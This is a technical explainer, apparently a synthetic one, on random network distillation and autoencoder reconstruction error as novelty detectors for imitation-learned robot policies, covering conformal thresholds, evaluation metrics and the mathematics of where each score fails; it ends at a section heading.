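# Random network distillation and reconstruction error as novelty scores for imitation-learned robot policies

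## How the two scores are computed

In imitation learning, a person performs a task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations (camera images, plus readings such as joint positions). The trained network is called an imitation-learned policy. Many current policies are generative, meaning that they sample their actions from a learned distribution, usually by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a plausible output. Each sample is typically an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first few actions in the chunk, and then the policy generates the next one. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task.

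An imitation-learned policy outputs an action for every observation, even one unlike anything in the demonstrations. Engineers therefore run the policy alongside a novelty score, which should rise as the input departs from the nominal data, meaning the demonstrations or successful rollouts used to train the score. Reconstruction error and random network distillation (RND) are two such scores that don't require examples of failure. Reconstruction error is the mismatch between an input and an autoencoder's copy of it. RND measures the mismatch between the outputs of a trained network and a fixed random one.

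### Why the detector learns from nominal data alone

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from conditions the nominal data did not cover, and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. A change in the scene is the simplest way for a robot to encounter OOD inputs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy on demonstrations of cleaning up a spill with white and grey towels. The policy succeeded in 82% of 50 rollouts with familiar towels and in 52% with a green one.

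The policy's own errors can also produce unfamiliar inputs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to camera images that no demonstration contains because the demonstrator did not misalign the grasp. The policy's next action is then less accurate and takes the robot further from the demonstrated path. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this loop under its usual name, covariate shift.

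Suppose an imitation-learned policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps. If it always recovered at once, the expected number of bad steps would be about Tε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the worst case to a learner that cannot recover from a mistake, so that one mistake spoils up to T remaining steps and the total grows as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two expressions are 0.1 and 10. For continuous actions, which most robot arms use, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with T, even when the physical system is stable. These are worst cases. The same paper finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the exponential growth, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that practitioners have often found plain imitation effective. Even so, a low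 error on the demonstrations does not show that the robot will stay near them.

A classifier could be trained to recognise failures, but examples of failure are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to label. Xu and colleagues show that even when the task is just to put a square nut on a peg, the nut can slip out early or late, land at several different tilts, or never leave the table. Good policies also fail rarely. On a simulated task of moving a can between bins, Xu and colleagues' flow-matching policy succeeded in 98% of 1,000 rollouts, which leaves about 20 failures to learn from.

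Xu and colleagues cite a project that collected about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours, with the robot resetting itself, to train a failure classifier. That is manageable for one task, but the collection must be repeated for each new task, and the classifier may not recognise a failure unlike those in its training data. A score trained on nominal data avoids both problems, but it detects unfamiliarity instead of failure.

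### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network in two halves. The encoder maps an input x, say an image of 10,000 pixel values, to a much shorter vector z, say 50 numbers. This narrow point is the bottleneck. The decoder maps z back to an output x̂ of the original size. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖²

over the nominal data, that is, the sum of squared differences between the entries of x and those of its copy. (Many implementations divide by the number of entries and report a mean squared error, which changes only the scale.) Since 50 numbers cannot hold 10,000 arbitrary ones, the network can lower its loss only by exploiting regularities that the nominal inputs share, such as a table edge that always crosses the image at the same height.

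After training, the weights stay fixed. For each new input x, the detector computes the reconstruction x̂ and uses the training error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the score. The hope is that the detector will reconstruct an input poorly if it lacks the regularities learned in training.

For example, suppose every nominal input is a pair of equal numbers and the bottleneck holds one number. An autoencoder that stores the pair's average and outputs it twice has zero training loss. It reconstructs (3, 3) exactly, so the score is 0. It reconstructs (3, 1) as (2, 2), so the score is 1² + 1² = 2.

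The usual reference for this idea is *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995). Their system, Hippo, trained an autoencoder only on positive examples of a concept, then classified a new instance by whether the network could reconstruct it. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, credit them with the basic principle, though others have some claim to it. Pomerleau's 1992 driving system already compared camera images with reconstructions, and *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* (2000) traces the approach to the Kohonen novelty filter, an autoencoder whose output is compared with its input to show which parts are novel. Around the same time as Hippo, Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso, with colleagues at Siemens Corporate Research, trained an autoencoder on spectra from healthy motors. In laboratory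 tests, it reconstructed measurements from a faulty motor less well. Their problem is close to the robot problem because a factory has many recordings of working motors and few of motors about to break.

### Random network distillation

RND replaces copying with an arbitrary prediction task. The recipe has four steps:

1. Build a target network g, give it random weights and freeze them. It maps an input x to a vector of m numbers, which have no meaning.
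2. Build a second network f, the predictor, with an output of the same length.
3. Train f on the nominal data to minimise the average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖². Nobody has to label anything, because g supplies the right answers.
4. For a new input, run both networks and take ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² as the score.

"Distillation" means training one network to imitate the outputs of another. Training brings f's outputs closer to g's on the nominal inputs and similar ones, but nothing forces the two networks to agree on other inputs.

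Random network distillation was developed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In some video games, rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added a bonus reward for reaching novel states. An older kind of bonus shrinks with the number of visits n to a state, for instance as 1/√n, but counting is useless when nearly every screen image occurs only once. Prediction error can replace the count if a network is trained on everything the program has seen so far and the program is given a bonus where the network's error is still high.

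Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: the predictor has seen too few similar examples, the target is partly random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity to represent the target, or training stopped short of the best fit. Only the first signals novelty. Earlier bonuses used the error in predicting the next observation, which stays high in front of a television showing static, however long the program watches. Predicting the output of a random network g removes the second and third causes, because g is a fixed function of x and the designer can choose a g that the predictor is able to represent. Imperfect training still adds error to the score that doesn't reflect novelty.

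If demonstrators sometimes steer a robot to the left of an obstacle and sometimes to the right, the next action remains unpredictable no matter how many demonstrations there are. A score based on errors in predicting that action would therefore stay high even in a familiar place. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target g(x) has a single value for each input x.

The target does not have to be random. Burda and colleagues mention earlier work that used the error in predicting a constant zero as a bonus. But a network can easily learn to output zero everywhere, which gives every input the same score. A target network with random weights has outputs that vary with the input, so f can still make errors on unfamiliar inputs.

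The score could also become flat if a good enough optimiser found an f equal to g on every input. Burda and colleagues tested this in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying the share of the other digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as its share rose, so ordinary training did not copy g everywhere, at least for small images of digits. Burda and colleagues also relate the error to the disagreement within an ensemble of networks.

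Burda and colleagues normalise the inputs because the frozen target cannot adapt to their scale. They warn that without normalisation the target's output may barely vary and carry little information about the input. They subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.

Robot versions of RND differ in network design and in how they compute the score. Römer and colleagues use a target with four fully connected layers and a predictor with six, to give the predictor spare capacity, and train for 250 passes over the data. They use the distance ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ as the score instead of its square. This doesn't change the ranking of single inputs, but it gives a large spike less weight when a detector sums scores over several steps. Xu and colleagues use the squared distance, and in simulation they base the RND network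 on the policy's architecture at a quarter of its size.

### What the networks receive as input

Both methods work for any fixed-length list of numbers x, and the choice of x determines what "novel" can mean.

Raw pixels are the most direct input, and Burda and colleagues used them for games. With pixels as input, any visual change can affect the score, whether or not it matters to the task.

A second option is the embedding, the vector into which the policy's encoder turns an observation before the policy generates actions. Römer and colleagues freeze that encoder and feed its output to both f and g. In their simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, this reduces the input from 3 × 512 × 512 = 786,432 image values to 64. They argue that anomalies in the embedding are more indicative of failure than anomalies in the image, because the policy acts on the embedding. They also argue that a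 ready-made encoder allows training on a small dataset. The drawback is that if the encoder discards a difference between two scenes, no score computed from the embedding can reflect it.

Xu and colleagues join the observation features to the action chunk the policy has just generated. For the nut-on-peg task, x contains 274 numbers for the observation and 160 for the actions. The score can then rise because the scene is unusual, the planned motion is unusual, or an ordinary motion doesn't fit the scene. However, the network may not use all of x. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple robot-state readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features.

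### From a score to an alarm

A novelty score needs a threshold above which it counts as too high. According to Rausch and colleagues, Japkowicz and colleagues based the threshold on the largest reconstruction error on any training example. Later work preferred a high percentile of the training errors, such as the 99th, so that a single unusual training image could not determine the threshold.

A limit set for individual images can cause frequent false alarms, because a rollout contains many images. If each nominal image has a 1% chance of crossing the limit and a rollout has 50 images, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the images are independent, which consecutive images are not, so the real figure will differ. A limit set from the training images is also likely to be too low, because the network has fitted those images and its errors on them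 tend to be lower than on new nominal images.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate, deals with both. Römer and colleagues give the simplest version. Collect n new successful rollouts, the calibration set. Keep only the highest score that each one reached. Choose the false-alarm rate δ that you can tolerate, and compute the rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

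where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n maxima. If any score in a later rollout exceeds it, the alarm goes off.

Suppose ten calibration rollouts peaked at 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1.

| Rollouts n | δ | (n + 1)(1 − δ) | Rank k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 8.8 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 10 | 3.1, the largest |
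| 10 | 0.05 | 10.45 | 11 | none: there is no eleventh value |
| 19 | 0.05 | 19 | 19 | the largest of 19 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 48.45 | 49 | the second largest of 50 |

If an eleventh successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the first ten, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. Setting the threshold at the largest of the ten maxima therefore gives a false alarm probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Any lower threshold would raise that probability, so for δ = 0.05 the rule returns an infinite threshold and the alarm never sounds. In general, a finite threshold requires n to be at least 1/δ − 1, which is nine rollouts for δ = 0.1, 19 for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01.

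This limit affects robot experiments. Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten rollouts for each of their two real-world tasks and averaged results over ten values of 1 − δ from 0.90 to 0.99. Under the exact rule, only 0.90 gives a finite constant threshold. An ordinary quantile of the ten maxima is always finite but never exceeds the largest of them, so the false-alarm bound is still 1/11 at best. Xu and colleagues noticed a related effect on their hardware tasks, where the calibration quantile stopped changing for small δ.

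A constant threshold also doesn't account for how scores change during a task. They may be low at the start of a rollout and high during a delicate grasp, so Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary with time. They split the calibration rollouts into two groups, average the first group's scores at each time step, and use the second group to find how far above that average a successful rollout's score may rise at any point. The false-alarm bound again covers the whole rollout. Römer and colleagues sum the scores over a short window of recent steps and compare the sum with the threshold, so that one unusual frame does not trigger the alarm.

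The guarantee limits false alarms only on successful rollouts that resemble the calibration rollouts. If the lighting changes, for example, the bound no longer applies, even if the policy still succeeds. The bound is also on the average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With ten rollouts and the largest of their maximum scores as the threshold, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%. Römer and colleagues add that the proof strictly requires calibration rollouts that were not used to train the score, but they calibrated on the training rollouts and report that this worked well.

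The guarantee does not limit missed failures. The infinite threshold in the table satisfies it but detects no failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a bound on missed failures would need failure data, which the approach is designed to work without.

### How researchers measure a detector

Testing whether a detector catches failures requires rollouts with known outcomes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the detector flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it leaves unflagged. The conformal bound applies to 1 − TNR, the share of successful rollouts that the detector wrongly flags.

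Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 90% of the time. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 1, so its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, is 0.5. A detector that flags every rollout also scores 0.5, as does a coin toss. Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, which weights the TPR by the share of successful rollouts and the TNR by the share of failed ones, so the rarer outcome counts for more.

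Detection time is the moment of the first alarm. Xu and colleagues measure it in time steps from the start of the rollout and compare it with the average length of a successful rollout, because an alarm has little practical use after the task should have ended. Römer and colleagues divide it by the maximum episode length, giving a number between 0 and 1, and include only failures that the detector correctly flagged.

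A detector that flags every rollout at the first step gets a perfect detection time of 0, so Römer and colleagues put detection time in brackets whenever TPR or TNR falls below 0.4. They also propose timestep-wise accuracy, which is balanced accuracy with a discount for delay. A failure flagged 30% of the way through the maximum episode length counts as 0.7 of a detection, and one flagged at the end counts as 0.

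## What the mathematics says about reconstruction error

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is low on every input that the network can copy, so what the score measures depends on which inputs those are. For the simplest autoencoders, we can determine this set of inputs exactly.

### The linear case

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder multiplies the input by one matrix and the decoder multiplies the result by another. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989) showed that such a network, at its lowest possible training error, reconstructs inputs the same way as principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. A linear autoencoder whose bottleneck holds d numbers keeps the part of the input that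 lies along the first d components and discards the rest.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, restate the result and build on it. Write each input x as a row of n numbers, and let V be the n × d matrix whose columns are unit vectors along the first d components. At the optimum the encoder is VC and the decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix. C scrambles the code, but it cancels in the reconstruction:

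x̂ = xVCC⁻¹Vᵀ = xVVᵀ.

This is the projection of x onto the subspace that the d components span, meaning the point of the subspace nearest to x. The score ‖x − x̂‖² is then the squared distance from x to the subspace. (If the data are not centred on zero, the network needs bias terms, which learn the mean, and the subspace passes through the mean instead of the origin.)

A point can be close to the subspace but far from the training data. For example, the earlier autoencoder, which replaces both numbers in a pair with their average, could have training points (t, t) with t between −1 and 1. The first principal component is then the diagonal, and the squared error of any (a, b) is (a − b)²/2, which is zero whenever a = b, even far outside the training range.

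| Input | Distance to the nearest training point | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 12.7 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The far point has a reconstruction error of 0, but the near one does not. The error also doesn't measure how rare an input is in the training data. If 999 of 1,000 training points lay near the origin and one lay at (1, 1), a new input at (1, 1) would still have an error of 0.

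Bouman and Heskes prove the general version. Choose any d numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Because the columns of V are unit vectors at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the network copies a exactly. To get far from a training point xᵢ, start at its projection and move by c within the subspace, to a = xᵢVVᵀ + cVᵀ. The error is still zero, and by Pythagoras

‖xᵢ − a‖² = ‖xᵢ − xᵢVVᵀ‖² + ‖c‖²,

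which grows without limit as c gets longer. To leave all the training points behind at once, start at the outer edge of the projected data and move outwards. For any distance you name, some input lies further than that from every training example and has zero error. No positive threshold will flag it.

The proof shows that such inputs exist, but not that a robot will encounter them. A random input almost never falls exactly on the subspace, but changes in a robot's surroundings are not random. For example, if the brightness of the lamp over the table varied a little during the demonstrations, brightness may be one of the retained components. A much brighter scene would then lie roughly along a direction that the network reconstructs well.

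### Networks with ReLUs

Practical autoencoders are not linear. Most use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes return to the diagonal data and point out that a ReLU network can fit them with the linear network's weights, plus a bias large enough to keep the unit switched on for all the training points. One such network computes

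h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2)

and outputs h/2 − 1 twice. For (10, 10), h is 22 and the output is (10, 10), so the error is again 0. For (−10, −10), h is 0, the output is (−1, −1) and the squared error is 162. The ReLU has made the network safe in one direction only.

For larger networks, Bouman and Heskes offer an intuition instead of a proof. Far enough beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a single linear map. The error then depends on how closely that map reproduces its input. If it shrinks a displacement by 1%, a point 10 units out has a squared error of about 0.01, and a point 1,000 units out has one of about 100. Zero error at every distance requires an exact match between encoder and decoder, which a trained network may not have. Low error at moderate distances requires only an approximate match, and Bouman and Heskes found such low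 errors in experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

Other activation functions behave differently. A sigmoid, for example, levels off for large inputs, so the code cannot keep growing and the reconstruction cannot keep up with the input as it grows. For camera images, bounded pixel values also limit how large the input can get, but embeddings may not be bounded.

### Gaps between clusters

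An autoencoder can also accurately reconstruct inputs that fall in gaps within the training data. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder with a one-dimensional bottleneck on points from two separate patches of a plane. As the bottleneck value moves from one end of its range to the other, the decoder's output traces a continuous curve, which has to cross the gap between the patches. Some points in the gap had lower errors than some of the nominal points. The training loss doesn't penalize this because it includes only nominal inputs. Bouman and Heskes found a low-error band between two clusters even in a sigmoid network.

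This may be the more worrying failure for a robot. When some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the position halfway between the two paths is directly in front of the obstacle. An autoencoder trained on positions might copy that position well. Checking that every number lies within its training range would catch (10, 10) but not the halfway position.

### Explanations for well-copied anomalies

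Geometry of this kind is one of several published explanations. In *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, You, Cui and colleagues (2022) blame an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to pass any input through unchanged. They describe this as a problem for models that must cover many kinds of object at once. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports the same shortcut on toy data with a single class, and treats interference between classes as a separate problem.

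In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) reply that a narrow enough bottleneck makes the shortcut impossible. If linear layers compress D features to d numbers and expand them back to D, they can pass every input through unchanged only if the product of a D × d matrix and a d × D matrix equals the D × D identity. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknowns, and Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution exists when d < D/2. Counting equations is not a rigorous argument, but comparing ranks is simpler and gives a stronger result. The product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D, so the shortcut is impossible for any d below D.

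A network that cannot copy every input may still copy the anomalies that matter. If every nominal input is three equal numbers and the bottleneck holds one number, the bottleneck is narrow enough by either condition, but the network still copies the anomaly (10, 10, 10). Cai and colleagues accept that abnormal regions can get through a narrow bottleneck. They advise shrinking it until the code can hold only the information in normal images. They tested this on medical scans using AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input (0.5 is chance).

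| Numbers in the bottleneck | AUC, chest X-rays (RSNA) | AUC, brain scans (Brain Tumor) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

A bottleneck of four numbers works best for the X-rays, but on the brain scans it scores 16 points below the best size. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) also finds that the best size differs between datasets, and that more varied normal data tend to need a wider bottleneck. This advice is hard to follow because drawing up such a table requires examples of anomalies, and people choose reconstruction error for situations where they have none.

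An autoencoder may also reconstruct an anomaly well because the anomaly shares parts with the training data, and this can happen even with a fairly narrow bottleneck. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that an anomaly made of familiar local patterns, such as edges, is easy to copy. Yoon and colleagues tested the idea by training autoencoders on nine handwritten digits and using the tenth as the anomaly. When the tenth digit was 1, the AUC was only 0.131, so the unseen digit usually got a lower error than the digits used in training. When they blanked out half of each digit, the AUC was 0.523, barely better than guessing. The network could reconstruct each stroke, but the error didn't measure whether the strokes belonged together.

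Many robot failures leave familiar objects in the wrong arrangement, such as a nut dropped on the table in the nut-on-peg task of Xu and colleagues.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points out that classifiers tend to produce smaller internal activations on unfamiliar images, and that smaller vectors tend to have smaller reconstruction errors. In the diagonal example, (0.5, −0.5) scores 0.5, but (0.05, −0.05), which departs from the diagonal in the same direction, scores only 0.005. An autoencoder without bias terms even copies an image of all zeros perfectly. Zhou therefore normalises the distance. The same problem would affect any detector that reconstructs a policy's embeddings, if the policy's encoder also produces smaller vectors in unfamiliar scenes.

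More than one of these explanations can apply to the same anomaly. Making the bottleneck narrower than its input removes only the identity shortcut.

### Repairs and their costs

The cheapest repair adds a check on the code itself. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training codes, and measure how far a new code z lies from them:

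D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how many standard deviations a code is from the mean, allowing for correlations. The new score adds D and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out nominal data. If t is spread evenly in the diagonal example, the code of (10, 10) is about 17 standard deviations from the mean, and no training code is further than about 1.7. The distance term therefore detects (10, 10), and the reconstruction error still detects (0.5, −0.5).

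Denouden and colleagues trained on one handwritten digit at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. With the bottleneck where plain reconstruction error worked best, the combined score had a higher AUC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8 but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

The extra computation is small, but the method assumes that the training codes form a single cluster. If they form two clusters, near −1 and 1, with a mean of 0, an input with a code of 0 has a distance of zero and looks more normal than any training point. Denouden and colleagues left data with several classes to future work. Bouman and Heskes are also sceptical of the method because some well-reconstructed anomalies in their experiments had codes close to those of normal data.

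In MemAE, a network by Gong and colleagues, the decoder receives a weighted average of stored codes instead of the input's own code. The network learns these N codes during training. It compares a new input's code with each stored code, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, sets the smallest weights to zero and rescales the rest. When Gong and colleagues trained MemAE on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, its output was a 5, so the error was large.

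A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged. If the stored codes in the diagonal example run from −1 to 1, the decoder can return at most (1, 1) for the input (10, 10), and the squared error is at least 162. But an average of two stored codes can fall in the gap between two clusters, so the memory limits interpolation less than extrapolation.

The reported gains are modest. AUC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on handwritten digits, from 0.571 to 0.609 on small colour photographs, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a surveillance video dataset. Gong and colleagues report that the memory takes about 0.4 of the roughly 26 milliseconds needed to process each video frame. A larger drawback is that errors on normal inputs can also become large, as Yoon and colleagues warn. Bouman and Heskes add that the network is harder to train. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a plain autoencoder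 with the best bottleneck for each dataset beat MemAE on all four medical datasets. That comparison is somewhat unfair to MemAE, whose bottleneck stayed at 16 numbers throughout.

Yoon and colleagues go furthest, and change the training objective. Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error ℓ(x) as a statement about probability:

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one. A plain linear autoencoder fails this requirement. In the diagonal example the error is zero along an endless line, so Ω is infinite and no probability distribution exists. Training the normalised version to make the nominal data probable has two effects. It lowers the error on nominal inputs, and it raises the error on samples drawn from the model's own distribution, which are inputs that the network currently copies well. If the network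 copies some anomaly, that anomaly should turn up among the samples, and training then pushes its error up.

With one digit held out, the average AUC over the ten digits rose from 0.677 to 0.955, and the result for the digit 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919. This is by far the largest improvement of the three, but it also requires the most training computation. Every training step needs new samples, and each sample takes dozens of small steps through the network. On images of 28 × 28 pixels, one pass over the data took ten minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, so the 50 passes that Yoon and colleagues used would take about eight hours. Scoring a new input is as fast as before. The method is also worse than a plain autoencoder when the bottleneck is small. With the digit 9 held out and eight numbers in the bottleneck, its AUC was 0.723, against 0.825 for the plain autoencoder. With 32 numbers,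 it was 0.926 against 0.525. Yoon and colleagues also chose their settings using a separate set of anomalous images, which a robot team may not have.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Its training loss penalizes these distributions for differing from a fixed one, usually a Gaussian centered at zero. This makes the VAE a probability model, so it provides two scores, the reconstruction error and the input's improbability under the model.

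The choice of score changes which points look novel. Yoon and colleagues note that a linear VAE is equivalent to a probabilistic form of PCA, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the data. In the diagonal example, suppose t is spread evenly and the data has added noise of variance 0.01 in every direction. The Gaussian's score divides the squared distance along each direction by the variance in that direction. The point (10, 10) then scores about 295, (0.5, −0.5) scores 50, and (1, 1), at the end of the training range, scores 3. But with the linear VAE's reconstruction error, (10, 10) scores about 0.04, because the penalty pulls its code only slightly towards zero, and it still looks more normal than (0.5, −0.5).

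Non-linear VAEs lose even the first of these advantages on some data. On the held-out digits, Yoon and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.839 with the VAE's reconstruction error and 0.813 with its likelihood, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder. When they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and used plain grey images as anomalies, the AUC was 0.002 with either VAE score and 0.006 with the plain autoencoder. In nearly every comparison, the grey image scored as more normal than a real photograph of the kind used in training. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) attributes such failures to low-level features, which carry over from one dataset to another and dominate the likelihood. On Cai and colleagues' medical scans, a VAE scored within about two points of a plain autoencoder with the same bottleneck.

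### What pixel error weights

The blank grey images also show that a flat image is easier to reconstruct than a textured one, whatever the network was trained on. Squared error gives each pixel the same weight, so large or detailed regions contribute most of the score.

For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, with a patterned cloth covering 5,000 of them and a nut covering 50. If the autoencoder is off by 0.1 on each cloth pixel, the cloth adds 5,000 × 0.1² = 50 to the score. If it gets the nut completely wrong, by 0.5 on each pixel, the nut adds 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. A new fold that raises the cloth's contribution by a quarter therefore adds as much to the score as a badly misplaced nut, though only the nut matters to the task.

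The score can even be lower for an abnormal image than for a nominal one. Training uses the limited bottleneck to encode whatever reduces the total error most, which may leave out a small object that appears in many positions. Suppose the network always reconstructs bare table where the nut should be. The missing nut then adds 12.5 to the error of every nominal image. If the nut falls off the table, the image matches the reconstruction better and the score drops.

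Zhou makes a related argument against reconstructing images: the network has to preserve many details that have nothing to do with novelty, which requires a wider bottleneck. Zhou instead reconstructs the features inside a trained classifier. The equivalent for a robot is to reconstruct the policy's embedding, so that an object's weight in the error no longer depends directly on how many pixels it covers. But the error is still the same sum, now over the embedding's entries, so the entries with the largest numerical range dominate it unless the designer rescales them.

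## What the mathematics says about random network distillation error

For linear networks, we can work out the RND score exactly, and it has most of the same blind spots as a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error. The derivation below uses only standard linear algebra and does not come from a published source.

### The linear case

Let the target be g(x) = Gx and the predictor f(x) = Wx, where x is a column of numbers, G and W are matrices with m rows, and neither network has bias terms. Both matrices start with random entries, and only W changes in training. Write D = W − G for the mismatch between them, so that the score is ‖Dx‖². One step of gradient descent on the nominal inputs x₁, …, x_N, with step size η, replaces D by

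D − 2ηD(x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ).

If a direction v is orthogonal to every nominal input, each xᵢᵀv is zero, so training never changes Dv, the mismatch in that direction. If training continues until f matches g exactly on the nominal inputs, the final mismatch is also zero on every weighted sum of them (the span of the data).

Now split a new input into x = p + r, where p is the nearest point of the span and r is the remainder, at right angles to it. The final mismatch is zero on p and keeps its initial value D₀ on r, so

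f(x) − g(x) = D₀r.

If the initial entries of W and G are independent with mean zero and variance σ², each entry of D₀ has variance 2σ². Averaged over the random draws, the score is

2mσ²‖r‖².

The average RND error is a constant times the squared distance from x to the span of the training data. A linear autoencoder without bias terms, with a bottleneck wide enough to keep every direction in the data, has a reconstruction error equal to that squared distance, ‖r‖². In the earlier example, where the training points (t, t) lie on a diagonal, RND gives (10, 10) a score of 0 and (0.5, −0.5) an average score of mσ².

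The two methods differ when the data vary slightly in every direction, for instance because of sensor noise. An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck still discards the directions with the least variation. But the data now span the whole space, so a fully trained linear RND predictor gives every input a score of 0, however novel it is.

In practice training stops earlier, which helps. The mismatch along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the centred data in that direction, so a linear predictor with limited training behaves like an autoencoder with a soft bottleneck. If the diagonal data has t spread evenly from −1 to 1 and added noise of variance 0.01, the variance is about 0.68 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it. When training has removed 99.9% of the mismatch along the diagonal, it has removed only about 10% of the mismatch across it, so the score still responds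 to (0.5, −0.5).

### Very wide networks

Real networks are not linear in their inputs. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks with infinitely wide layers, because the infinite width makes training simple enough to solve.

Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a training step raises a network's output at x′ a little. The output at x usually moves too, because the same weights produce both outputs. The kernel measures how strongly the two are tied:

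Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇ collects the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As the layers widen, each weight has to move less to produce the same change in the output. In the infinite limit, Θ stays fixed throughout training and no longer depends on the random draw.

Consider a network with one output, and let e₀(x) be the initial mismatch between predictor and target at x. If training runs until the predictor fits the nominal inputs exactly, Zanger and colleagues show that the final mismatch is

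e(x) = e₀(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) e₀(xᵢ).

The row of weights aᵢ(x) is Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, where Θ is the kernel and X stands for all the nominal inputs. The sum estimates the mismatch at x by interpolating from the mismatches at the nominal inputs. The interpolation is exact at each nominal input, so the error there is zero. If the kernel value between x and every nominal input is zero, all the weights are zero and the initial mismatch remains. With Θ(x, x′) = x · x′, the formula reduces to the linear result above.

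Their first theorem gives the distribution of e(x) over random starting weights. The outputs of an untrained, infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and some covariance κ(x, x′) between the outputs at two inputs. Since e(x) is a weighted sum of initial outputs, it is Gaussian with mean zero too, and its variance is

κₑ(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ aᵢκₑ(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼκₑ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

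where κₑ is the predictor's covariance plus the target's. Two different kernels are at work here. The covariance κₑ describes how far apart the two networks start, and Θ, which sets the weights aᵢ, describes how training on one input corrects the others.

### Equality with a deep ensemble

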